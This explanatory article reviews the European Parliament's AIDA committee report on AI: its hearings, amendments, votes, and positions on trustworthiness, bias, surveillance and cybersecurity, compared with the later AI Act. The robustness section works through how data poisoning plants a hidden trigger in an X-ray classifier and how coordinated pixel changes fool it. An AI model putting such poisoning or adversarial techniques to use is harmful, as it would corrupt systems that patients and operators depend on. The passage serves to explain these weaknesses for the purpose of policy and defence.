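# How the European Parliament's AIDA Report Treated AI Risk, Trustworthiness and Safety

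## The AIDA committee, its hearings and its report

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that studied artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2020 to March 2022. Its members held hearings with outside experts and wrote a report on what AI could do for the European Union (EU), what dangers it posed and which policies the EU should follow until 2030. The full Parliament adopted the report as a resolution on 3 May 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, was still a proposal. The report therefore shows what dangers European lawmakers saw in AI before general-purpose chatbots became widely used.

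### What kind of text it is

The European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber, makes law jointly with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Parliament's standing committees, each responsible for a field such as the internal market or civil liberties, examine those proposals. Parliament can also set up a special committee, which studies one subject for a limited time and has no legislative role.

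AIDA appointed Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), as its rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and negotiates changes with the other political groups. He wrote an own-initiative report, meaning that the committee took up the subject without a Commission proposal. Once the full Parliament adopts such a report, it becomes a resolution, a formal statement of opinion that neither the Commission nor the member states have to follow. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that own-initiative reports only send a political message.

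The European Parliament created AIDA in June 2020, by 574 votes to 41 with 72 abstentions. Its *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave the committee three tasks: to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, to investigate the challenges of deploying it and its contribution to business value and growth, and to study the strategies of countries outside the EU. AIDA was to use this work to produce a roadmap of common objectives for the standing committees. Neither safety nor fundamental rights appears in the three tasks. They came in through the four Commission papers that AIDA had to start from, which included a White Paper on "excellence and trust" in AI and a report on safety and liability. The mandate therefore already had the economic slant that members later fought over, before Voss began writing.

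The committee had 33 members and a twelve-month term, which Parliament later extended. At the first meeting, on 23 September 2020, the members elected as chair Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020).

### From hearings to case studies

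AIDA usually produced a working paper after a hearing. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on 'AI, Agriculture and Food Security'*, for example, covers a hearing that AIDA held with the agriculture committee on 14 June 2021, with two panels of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The paper summarises the main points of both panels and then gives comments from the political groups, so party positions were on record well before anyone drafted the report.

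Six other working papers, published between February and June 2021, match the six case studies at the centre of the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022): health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, the labour market, and the future of democracy. For each field the committee set out opportunities, risks and obstacles. One further chapter covers the EU's place in global competition, and another sets out a roadmap of recommendations.

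The hearings that dealt with risk included these:

- **1 March 2021 (probable date):** AI in external policy, including cybersecurity and autonomous weapons, with the Foreign Affairs Committee.
- **15 April 2021:** AI and the future of democracy, with the special committee on foreign interference.
- **27 May 2021:** AI in cancer care and the privacy of patients' data, with the special committee on beating cancer.
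- **30 November 2021:** AI and bias.

The March date is inferred. Minutes from the European Parliament (2021) list AIDA and the vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee in the same meeting that day, and the Parliament's working paper on the joint hearing is dated March 2021. Notices from IEU Monitoring, a news site on EU affairs, give the date of the democracy hearing, and the site also announced the cancer hearing.

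Experts spoke about discrimination and algorithmic accountability at the European Parliament's *AIDA hearing on "AI and Bias"* (2021), three weeks after Voss had presented his draft on 9 November. Members could bring what they learned there into the report only through amendments, which were due by 16 December. None of the report's six case studies is devoted to bias. Voss wrote in the draft that the case studies reflected "the main topics" of the hearings, which became "some of the main topics" in the final report.

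### The AI Act on a parallel track

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven months into AIDA's work. The proposal sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. It banned a few practices, among them social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid, could go on the market only if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of chatbots and users of deepfake tools mainly had to disclose the use of AI. All other uses carried no new obligations. A system's category depended on its intended purpose, and the proposal had no separate rules for models without a single purpose.

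AIDA's members followed the same logic in their report, tying legal requirements to the likelihood and severity of harm (paragraph 19) and asking for regulation only of the uses that carry risk (paragraph 17). They had no vote on the Act as a committee, but the rapporteurs for the two committees that did, on the internal market and on civil liberties, were the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and Tudorache. Both sat on AIDA, so two of the people who shaped the report were also drafting Parliament's position on the law.

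The report's influence on the Act was contentious at the time. Bertuzzi quoted parliamentary officials who warned against exaggerating the connection, and he reported that colleagues accused Voss of trying to link the two files. Voss secured his wording on the risk-based approach, police use of AI and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The members left the dispute over facial recognition to the Act. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that on 30 June 2022, after AIDA had been dissolved, the two responsible committees were still debating some 3,000 amendments to the Act.

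### From a "fight for survival" to a "priority"

Voss opened the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) by writing that Europe had once set the world's technical standards and was now losing a global race for technology to the United States and China. He used the word "existential" three times, but never about AI itself. He applied it to digital espionage, low-scale warfare and disinformation by authoritarian states in paragraph 4, to Europe's commercial decline in paragraph 6, and to technical standards written outside Europe in paragraph 155.

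He was much calmer about the technology. He attributed many fears of AI to hypothetical concepts such as superintelligence, and he considered most systems in use harmless. Presenting the draft, he told the committee that regulators had a duty to help move public debate from the possible downsides of AI to its benefits, according to Research Professional News' *German politician describes most artificial intelligence systems now in use*. The draft uses the vocabulary of existential risk for a different subject from the one AI safety researchers mean, which is the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity.

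According to Bertuzzi, the progressive groups found this framing too focused on an international contest in which the EU was inevitably falling behind. In the first of five volumes of amendments that the European Parliament published, nine members of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), including Benifei, proposed deleting paragraph 6, as did the German member Damian Boeselager on behalf of the Greens. Socialist members also proposed deleting paragraphs 4 and 5.

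Those paragraphs survived, but with much of their content replaced. Paragraph 6 is the clearest case, because the final wording echoes proposals from several sides. Members of Renew had proposed replacing the warning that a slow EU would become a "digital colony" with one that it would have to submit to rules set by others. The Italian member Sabrina Pignedoli had proposed removing the word "existential" and calling the technology race a priority. Voss and his EPP colleagues had themselves offered to drop the colony wording, but wanted to say instead that the EU would be at the mercy of China and the United States. Paragraph 5, originally a complaint that foreign companies were taking Europe's best ideas and talent, became an account of market concentration, almost word for word as the Greens and two Socialists had proposed.

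| Subject | Draft, November 2021 | Report, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The global contest over technology | "a fight for survival for the EU" (para. 6) | "a priority in the EU" (para. 6) |
| The price of acting too slowly | becoming "a digital colony of China, the US and other states" (para. 6) | having "to follow rules and standards set by others" (para. 6) |
| Espionage and disinformation | "an existential threat to our democratic societies" (para. 4) | they "challenge democratic societies" (para. 4) |
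| Who manipulates people with digital tools | "authoritarian states and their proxies" (para. 4) | "some corporate actors" and "autocratic governments" (para. 4) |
| Standards written outside Europe | "an existential threat to our democracy and prosperity" (para. 155) | "a challenge to political stability and economic competitiveness" (para. 294) |
| AI systems now in use | the "vast majority" are "almost or even completely risk-free" (para. 14) | the "majority" are "low-risk" (para. 17) |
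| What should guide regulation | the benefits of AI (para. 156) | "both these benefits and risks" (para. 295) |

The rows most relevant to risk cover who manipulates people, the AI systems now in use and what should guide regulation. With the rivalry between states toned down, the committee had room for other sources of harm, namely companies that manipulate their users and AI systems that go wrong in ordinary use. However, the report still ends with a chapter entitled "an urgent call for action!", and the urgency is still about Europe's standing in the world. Voss's explanatory statement, which he attached on his own responsibility as rapporteur and which members did not vote on, also kept its old tone. In it he still described AI as "merely a tool for data processing" and advised against focusing on threats.

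Members tabled 1,384 amendments, according to the numbering in the European Parliament's last volume of amendments. The figure probably overstates the resistance to Voss, because a character limit had forced him to leave many recommendations out of the draft, and he announced that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments himself. That also helps explain why the text grew from 165 paragraphs to 304.

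By 10 February 2022, the members had finished redrafting only the first chapter and parts of the second, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated*. They had to vote six weeks later because the committee's mandate was about to expire.

### The votes

AIDA voted on its report on 22 March 2022, one day before its mandate ended. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), record that members adopted every compromise amendment, which voided the competing amendments on the same passages. The committee then approved the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The EPP, the S&D, Renew, the Greens and two members without a group voted in favour. Both votes against came from The Left, and the abstentions came from two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists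 (ECR) and Identity and Democracy (ID).

The plenary vote on 3 May followed much the same lines: 495 in favour, 34 against and 102 abstentions. The breakdown in HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* looks like this:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 63 | 0 | 2 |
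| ID | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| ECR | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| No group | 25 | 5 | 6 |

Roll-call records do not give members' reasons for their votes, but The Left's amendments suggest that some of its members found the text too weak on at least one danger. They had asked for a total ban on weapons with any degree of autonomy and a halt to research on automating weapons. The committee called for a ban only on fully autonomous weapons (paragraph 292).

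In the final plenary debate, Voss again warned that Europeans who lost the lead would resign themselves to "the status of digital colonies", as Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) reports. His colleagues did not restore the phrase to the resolution. Plenary voted on some amendments before the final vote, but the first six paragraphs of the published resolution match the committee's text, including the softened passages on global competition. The resolution appears in the Official Journal (C 465 of 6 December 2022), whose Polish edition prints it as the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022).

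## Trustworthy AI, bias and surveillance

AIDA's members wanted AI in Europe to be "human-centric" and "trustworthy" (paragraphs 7 and 130). Both terms were central to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group, a panel appointed by the Commission. The experts considered AI human-centric if it served people and the common good and aimed to improve human welfare and freedom. Trustworthy AI had to obey the law, follow ethical principles and be robust. They included robustness because even a well-meant system can cause accidental harm.

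The experts turned this definition into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The European Parliament's report lists the guidelines among its sources, but it neither defines trustworthy AI nor sets out the seven requirements together. All seven appear in its 304 paragraphs, often far apart. Paragraph 18 comes closest to a list, but it names "trustworthiness" alongside transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability and responsibility, whereas the experts had used the term to cover all seven requirements.

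Members were also vague about how binding these ideas should be. Voss's draft sorted ethical principles into three tiers. Avoiding harm and respecting human dignity would be mandatory. Human-centric AI, transparency and explainability would be good practice, and "sustainable AI", in line with the United Nations' development goals for 2030, would be a separate tier. The draft would only encourage most companies to follow the two lower tiers (draft paragraphs 111 to 113). The committee dropped the tiers but kept much of the ranking. Paragraph 137 still puts "fundamental, mandatory principles" first and still describes human-centric AI as a good practice.

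### Trust as protection and as a selling point

Members had two reasons for wanting trustworthy AI, one of which was to protect people. In paragraph 7, Voss had called AI the control centre of a new layer of data, which he compared to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The committee replaced this description with a warning that AI could reduce human agency, and added that AI should not take the place of human autonomy.

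The other reason was commercial. Members expected safeguards to increase citizens' trust, "thereby making them embrace the benefits of AI" (paragraph 18). They called transparency and trustworthiness essential to EU companies' competitive advantage (paragraph 70), and they hoped early regulation would help Europe export trustworthy AI worldwide (paragraph 104). They also proposed awareness campaigns that, alongside a sound legal framework, would help reduce citizens' concerns (paragraph 224).

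This argument has some merit. AIDA's mandate was mainly economic, and a member who cared most about competitiveness could support safeguards on these grounds. But it holds only where buyers can tell a trustworthy product from a bad one and are free to refuse the bad one. Members offered no evidence in paragraph 70 that the market rewards trustworthiness. Many of the people most exposed to AI also do not buy or choose it, such as employees whose employer installs monitoring software and benefit claimants whose claims are checked for fraud by an AI system.

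A campaign can also increase people's trust in AI without making any system safer or more trustworthy. Members warned in paragraph 57, on automation bias, that people can trust a machine too much. Elsewhere in the report, however, they mostly treated distrust as an obstacle to overcome and seldom asked when it was justified.

### Risk as a matter of use

The committee's view of risk starts from how people use AI. After reviewing the case studies, members concluded that some uses were risky or harmful, and that the cause was "not necessarily" a specific technology but its area of application (paragraph 96). The committee added the words "not necessarily". Voss had also written that lawmakers should not regulate AI as a technology, which the committee changed to "not always" (paragraph 133). These changes allowed for rules on the technology itself, which lawmakers later needed for models with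 no fixed use.

The size of a risk then depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be (paragraph 19). Members gave no formula, but risk analysts often multiply the two:

risk = probability × severity

On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm rated 1,000, perhaps a death, equals the certainty of a harm rated 1, perhaps a passing annoyance. Members had a reason to treat such cases differently, because in paragraph 134 they added irreversibility as a criterion. Under that paragraph, a regulator should classify a system as high-risk according to its concrete use and context and the nature, probability, severity and potential irreversibility of the harm that "can be expected".

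Voss's draft had a longer list of criteria (paragraph 109), including the system's complexity and autonomy, the techniques behind it and the likelihood of the worst-case scenario. The committee removed all of these. Although it had softened his principle that only the uses of AI matter, it also deleted the criteria that would have directed a regulator's attention to the system itself.

On legal duties, Voss wanted safeguards only for high-risk uses and would have let businesses regulate themselves for all others. He thought developers' own risk assessments, market surveillance and later enforcement would be robust enough. Members added third-party assessment (paragraph 141) and suggested that many low-risk uses might need transparency rules (paragraph 133).

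The weak point in this scheme is that someone has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Members conceded in paragraph 85 that even experts may struggle to predict what new AI technologies will do, so they concluded that legislators should take account of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection. In paragraph 19, however, they wanted precaution only "when justified", and they did not explain what would justify it. If a new system has no track record, a regulator who waits for evidence of high risk will leave it alone, while one who follows the precautionary principle may restrict it.

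The committee's claim that most AI systems in use are "low-risk" (paragraph 17) has a similar problem. It is easier to defend than Voss's "risk-free", because it does not rule out harm. But neither Voss nor the committee gives a count, and both use automatic translation as an example. By the committee's own theory, translation cannot be low-risk in itself. Translation errors do little damage in a menu but can decide where someone lives if they occur in an asylum interview. The number of harmless systems is also a poor guide to total harm, since a single system can make decisions about many people.

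### The causes of bias

In paragraph 16, members called it "demonstrably clear" that some AI systems, deployed without safeguards, had already led to racial and sex discrimination. Voss's version of the paragraph contained no similar statement.

The AIDA report traces bias to several causes (paragraph 93). The data used to train and test a system may be too scarce, or may not represent vulnerable groups well enough. The people who define the system's task may build in a bias, for example by treating arrest records as a measure of crime when they also reflect where police choose to patrol. A development team whose members are too alike may repeat its own prejudices, and a biased developer may tamper with the algorithm. Discrimination in society is also a cause, because a system trained on data that reflects it will learn to discriminate (paragraph 94).

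The committee changed Voss's account of bias in two places. It deleted his suggestion that overly strict data protection could cause bias by limiting the supply of data. It also replaced his conclusion that no algorithm is completely impartial and objective (draft paragraph 69) with the less sceptical view that developers can sometimes correct biases and that people should use AI to reduce discrimination.

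Some of the committee's claims are too strong. Members wrote in paragraph 84 that the shortage of women in technical jobs "inevitably results in biased algorithms", but in paragraph 93 they called a lack of diversity only a possible cause. They also wrote that one of the most efficient ways to reduce bias is to make as much non-personal data as possible available for training. More data can help when a group is missing from the sample, but not when the sample accurately records unfair treatment. A developer who wants to know whether a system disadvantages women also needs data that distinguish women from men, which members asked for in paragraph 229.

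### The hearing of 30 November 2021

Bias was not a central topic for AIDA at first, but members gave it a separate hearing after experts raised it, according to *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023), a study of the transcripts of two AIDA hearings. IEU Monitoring reported that the chair, Dragoş Tudorache, wanted to avoid copying the discrimination of the past into the digital world and saw AI as a chance to "reduce or even eliminate" bias in society.

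Seven experts spoke, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021). The first panel consisted of Michael O'Flaherty, director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights; Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist; Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry association BSA; and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now. The second consisted of the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, Dana Rao of the software company Adobe and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates.

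Chiappetta summarises the experts' evidence without specifying which points came from Gebru or O'Flaherty. The experts told members that AI systems learn from historical data and so do not reflect the progress societies have made against discrimination. They added that bias can be accidental, negligent or intentional, and that each kind needs its own remedy.

Members disagreed more than the final text suggests. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist, pointed out that racism and sexism can appear even when the data are representative. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the ECR, doubted that a decision based on objective and well-structured data could be discriminatory. He thought that discarding such a decision because it favoured some groups might amount to "manipulating the technology" for political ends. The experts' evidence went against his view, because accurate data about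 an unequal society still reflect its inequalities.

Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left asked how governments could keep their own systems from penalising the most vulnerable, and he cited two cases. Austria had used an algorithm to score people's job prospects and prioritise services by those scores. Dutch authorities had used one to look for benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. The committee mentioned neither case in its report. It asked governments to offer AI-based public services to all citizens within five years, though with human contact and offline alternatives (paragraph 232).

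Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, questioned whether authorities should use algorithms for some decisions at all. She suggested requiring a human who could explain and justify the decision, which she considered different from human oversight of an algorithm. Members did not take up this distinction in the report, where they generally asked for human oversight and treated the use of AI as a given.

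Chiappetta's main criticism is that members understood AI too poorly to regulate it well, and that some even thought of it as sentient. The evidence that they thought it sentient is thin. One example is a question from Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the ID group, who asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria and so develop biases of artificial origin. AI can do this without being sentient, since a recruitment system trained on past hires may learn that a postcode or a hobby predicts who got the job and then select on it without being programmed to. Chiappetta also concedes that party politics shape what members ask in public, so their questions are an uncertain guide to what they know.

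The criticism of undefined terms is stronger. Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish member of the EPP, told the hearing that lawmakers had to define a fair outcome before anyone could choose how to measure it. A hiring tool can select the same share of men and women and still wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Equalising one of these rates may make the other unequal, so someone has to decide which matters more. Members listed fairness among their principles in paragraph 18 but never defined it.

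### Testing and its limits

Del Castillo Vera also said that even a rigorously tested system may produce biased results in real use, and this point did reach the report. Voss's draft paragraph on removing bias contained no such warning. In the final version, members wrote that a tested system "will inevitably encounter real world scenarios" that differ from its training and testing data and may produce biased results there (paragraph 138). Members could still table amendments at the time of the hearing, so it may have prompted the addition, but she may equally have had the idea beforehand.

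A test of any machine learning system measures how it performs on a particular sample of cases. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that its developer tested on younger patients from another country, the test result is a poor guide to how the tool will perform on the hospital's own patients. Passing a test before sale is therefore weak evidence that a system will be fair in use.

In the same paragraph, members acknowledged that bias cannot always be removed completely, because error-free data are very difficult or nearly impossible to obtain. Voss had been blunter, calling many attempts to do so "frequently misguided". He was criticising the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which required training data to be complete and free of errors. Lawmakers later relaxed this requirement, and the Act as adopted in 2024 requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

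If bias cannot be eliminated in advance, checks have to continue for as long as a system is in use. The committee's remedies only partly follow from this. Members asked for:

- more transparent data sets and algorithms (paragraph 138)
- several layers of control over software and data (paragraph 94)
- diverse development teams and gender analysis in every AI risk assessment (paragraph 229)
- human oversight and a means of redress for people subject to AI decisions in law enforcement (paragraph 271)

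The AIDA report asked the EU only to "consider" making human rights due diligence mandatory, which would require companies to look for and prevent harm to people's rights. It proposed continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society (paragraph 230), but no general duty to keep testing each system for bias.

A year after the hearing, O'Flaherty argued for something closer to that in *Video blog by Michael O'Flaherty* (2022), calling for very close human supervision and permanent testing of every possible application. The same month, his agency, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, published *Bias in algorithms* (2022), which covers predictive policing and the detection of offensive speech and demonstrates how bias can grow over time. In policing, software sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes, the patrols record more crimes there, and the new records go back into the software,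 creating a loop that a single test before deployment would not reveal.

### Surveillance and manipulation

The committee's language on surveillance ranges from outright condemnation to a shrug:

| Practice | Members' position | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring of employees | condemned; "should not be allowed" | 80 |
| EU firms selling authoritarian regimes biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU | condemned | 89 |
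| Scoring of citizens by authorities, companies or individuals | "not in line with European values" | 89 |
| Public research funding for mass surveillance or social scoring | governments and the Commission should avoid it | 215 |
| AI surveillance in schools | a concern that calls for safeguards | 81 |
| Automated processing that opens the way to mass surveillance | a threat to fundamental rights | 88 |
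| Profiling by dominant online platforms | a risk to democracy and autonomy | 90 |
| Personalised messages that manipulate voters | a danger that calls for enforced transparency | 91 |
| Collection of biometric data with AI | may be damaging or beneficial | 87 |

Members were harshest about workplace monitoring. Voss had been "concerned" about it, but the committee called it an extreme abuse of workers' rights to privacy and dignity. In its recommendations, however, the committee asked governments to protect workers from "undue" surveillance and asked employers to inform and consult staff (paragraph 203). An employer who reads both passages could reasonably conclude that some monitoring is acceptable.

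The committee widened Voss's objection to social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits. He had objected only to "unrestricted" scoring "on a large scale" by public authorities. Members rejected "any form" of scoring by authorities and extended the objection to private companies, but they did not call for a ban.

AIDA held its hearing on democracy jointly with the special committee on foreign interference, and the report's chapter on democracy also covers foreign interference. Members described how platforms can spread disinformation and deepfakes, and how machine learning lets campaigners use personal data to write convincing messages for individual voters (paragraph 91). They also attributed part of the problem to platforms' incentives, since divisive language may keep users engaged and removing it therefore works against a platform's business model (paragraph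 92). The committee's main remedy, enforced transparency, tells voters who is targeting them but does not change those incentives. Members also expected little from automated moderation, which had so far performed poorly in tests of how well it handles context.

Biometrics divided the committee most visibly. Voss had called the use of AI to collect biometric data potentially "highly appropriate and beneficial", with examples ranging from finding victims of human trafficking to penalising illegal parking. He also wanted police to use real-time facial recognition "in select locations" against serious crime, and he suggested that good algorithms might be more neutral than human officers (draft paragraph 151), which fits poorly with his own doubts about impartial algorithms. Members removed the examples, the endorsement and the claim of neutrality but added no restriction, and the term "facial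 recognition" appears in none of the report's 304 paragraphs.

### From the policing resolution to the AI Act

On 6 October 2021, a month before Voss presented his draft, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Parliament called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people other than victims of crime, until the technology met fundamental rights standards. It also wanted a ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and an end to police use of private facial recognition databases. AIDA listed this resolution among its sources but repeated none of these demands.

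Although the committee had been silent on the issue, Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban real-time biometric identification in public places altogether, as part of its negotiating position on the AI Act. The member states wanted exceptions for the police, and the two sides compromised that December.

Under Article 5 of the Act as adopted in 2024, police may not use such systems in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These rules are much stricter than Voss's draft, but they still allow police to use the systems against serious crime, as he had argued they should.

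Article 5 is more specific than the report on other practices in the table. It prohibits social scoring by public and private bodies, as members had wanted, but only where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. It does not ban workplace monitoring as such, but systems that monitor and evaluate workers count as high-risk. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

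These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Those duties cover much of what worried members at the bias hearing, including software that ranks job applicants or decides who is entitled to benefits. Most were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws, and may never learn that the system was biased.

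## Robustness, cybersecurity and human control

An AI system is robust if it keeps working correctly despite errors in its data, changing conditions or attacks. The AIDA report treats robustness mainly as a matter of security and conflates three problems. Criminals and hostile states can use AI to attack people and computers. They can also attack AI systems, including those that help run hospitals and power grids. And AI systems can fail without being attacked. Each problem needs its own remedy, because better protection against hackers does not stop a forged video or fix a badly tested diagnostic tool.

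### Attacks made with AI

Paragraph 55 of the European Parliament's AIDA report covers AI-powered malware, identity theft and the manipulation of AI systems in a single sentence, with no examples or figures for malware. It then gives more space to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Members expected deepfakes to make people doubt genuine videos as well and to deepen political divisions.

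Voss had discussed deepfakes in a paragraph on cyberattacks, and committee members corrected this by adding that deepfakes "are not necessarily cyberattacks". Someone can publish a forged speech by a minister without breaking into a computer. The harm comes from what viewers believe, so members looked to transparency rules for a remedy.

Members wanted to answer attacks backed by foreign states with diplomacy: naming the attacker, ending financial aid and imposing sanctions (paragraph 283). In the draft report, Voss had also proposed that the EU consider AI counter-strikes against repeat offenders, in cooperation with NATO (draft paragraph 153). The committee adopted a vaguer statement that AI-powered defence works better with some offensive means, as long as their use complies with international law. This caution makes sense because attackers often work through other people's computers,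 so an automated counter-strike could hit a bystander.

### Attacks on AI systems

Paragraph 55 mentions data poisoning and adversarial inputs without explaining either. Data poisoning is tampering with the data an AI system learns from in order to mislead it. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to mislead the system once it is in use.

An attacker could target a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays by slipping a few hundred images of diseased lungs into its training data, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "healthy". The program may learn that the square means healthy. It would still pass tests on ordinary X-rays, which have no square, but it would miss the disease whenever the attacker added one.

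An adversarial input requires no access to the training data. Suppose the program reads 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports pneumonia if the total is above zero. A healthy patient's X-ray scores −0.5. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.0001, but the total effect is large:

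10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The score is now +0.5 and the program reports pneumonia, although a doctor would see no difference in the image. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score because its effects would mostly cancel out. Real image recognition systems are far more complicated, but small, coordinated changes can make them misclassify images too. A system can therefore classify noisy images accurately and still be easy to attack.

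The report's warnings about infrastructure are more concrete. Voss had praised AI in water, gas and electricity networks without mentioning attacks (draft paragraph 31). The committee added that AI would bring millions of components "with common vulnerabilities" into the energy networks (paragraph 41). A shared vulnerability could let one attacker control many devices at once. For example, if an attacker switched on 500,000 heating devices that each draw 2 kilowatts, demand would rise by a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies.

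In paragraph 56, members extended the warning to hospitals, banks, transport, the food chain and the space sector. They also toned down Voss's "massive AI cybersecurity threat" to "new vulnerabilities". Many of these weaknesses have little to do with AI itself. The heating devices could have the same flaw if they ran on conventional software, whereas data poisoning and adversarial inputs exploit how a system learns.

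### Failure without an attacker

The AIDA report gave less space to ordinary failures, which it mentioned at scattered points in its case studies. It noted that malfunctioning technology could lead to misdiagnosis (paragraph 22). It also warned that automated trading without human involvement had greatly amplified market movements in the past and was likely to do so again (paragraph 68). This can happen even when every program works as its developer intended. One program sells because prices are falling, which pushes prices down further and causes others to sell.

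Voss had written that the pandemic accelerated the use of AI, and the committee added that the pandemic had also revealed "some of the limitations" of AI in medical diagnosis (paragraph 26). The best evidence is the study that members cited there, the only machine learning study in the report's footnotes. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed AI models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans.

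They searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020. Two reviewers checked each paper independently at every stage. In the journal version of March 2021, which AIDA cites, the numbers were:

| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removal of duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 320 |
| Method documented well enough to reproduce | 62 |
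| Model of potential clinical use | 0 |

The reviewers then looked for flaws that could make a model appear better than it was. They found a high risk of such flaws in 55 of the 62 papers and could not rule them out in the other seven. Only 13 papers reported a test on data from a different source, and in one of those the test data included the model's training data.

Sixteen papers compared images of adult COVID-19 patients with a set of pneumonia images from children aged one to five. A model can score perfectly on such data by telling adults from children. In a hospital ward for adults, the same model would diagnose everyone with COVID-19. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images, and a model could still identify which data set an image came from, with a score of at least 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing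 and 1 is perfect.

This resembles data poisoning, except that the models learned a misleading clue their developers had given them by accident. Two widely used designs did better than the other X-ray models, with reported accuracies of 88 to 99 per cent. A buyer who relied on those results would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

"Some of the limitations" is a very mild summary of a review that found no usable model, even though the review does not prove that medical AI fails in general. The reviewers excluded most of the 320 relevant papers for poor documentation, which they did not treat as proof of a bad model, and researchers were working in a hurry during a pandemic. Elsewhere, members repeated Voss's claim that AI was already outperforming doctors' diagnoses in several instances (paragraph 22), after deleting the study he had cited for it.

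### Security over a product's whole life

The committee's technical remedies are mostly in paragraphs 276 to 286. Members proposed:

- cybersecurity requirements for all product groups, which the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, could in future cover (paragraph 277)
- security conditions in public purchasing, particularly in critical sectors (paragraph 278)
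- risk assessments by the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), sector by sector, starting with the most sensitive uses of AI (paragraph 279)
- independently evaluated security strategies for companies that develop or use AI (paragraph 280)
- duties over a product's entire life cycle, shared by every company in the supply chain (paragraph 281)
- rewards for people who find vulnerabilities, and support for audits (paragraph 286)

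These proposals work best against attacks on AI systems. The life-cycle duty is probably the most valuable, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses after a product goes on sale. ENISA's assessments could also reveal problems that a single manufacturer cannot see, such as a flawed component that many competing devices share.

Rewards for finding vulnerabilities work less well for AI than for conventional software. A programmer who learns of an ordinary flaw can usually fix it by changing a few lines of code. In the X-ray example, the weakness is spread over 10,000 weights, none of which is wrong by itself. The developer has to retrain the system, and the new version may have a similar weakness. Finding the weakness is still useful because a hospital that knows about it can restrict who may alter its images.

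None of these measures would reliably have caught the models that distinguished adults from children, because even a perfectly secure model can have that defect. The remedy is for people who know what the training data contained to test the model on patients from other hospitals. In paragraph 141, members supported outside assessment of AI products, but they did not say that assessors should use data from a different source.

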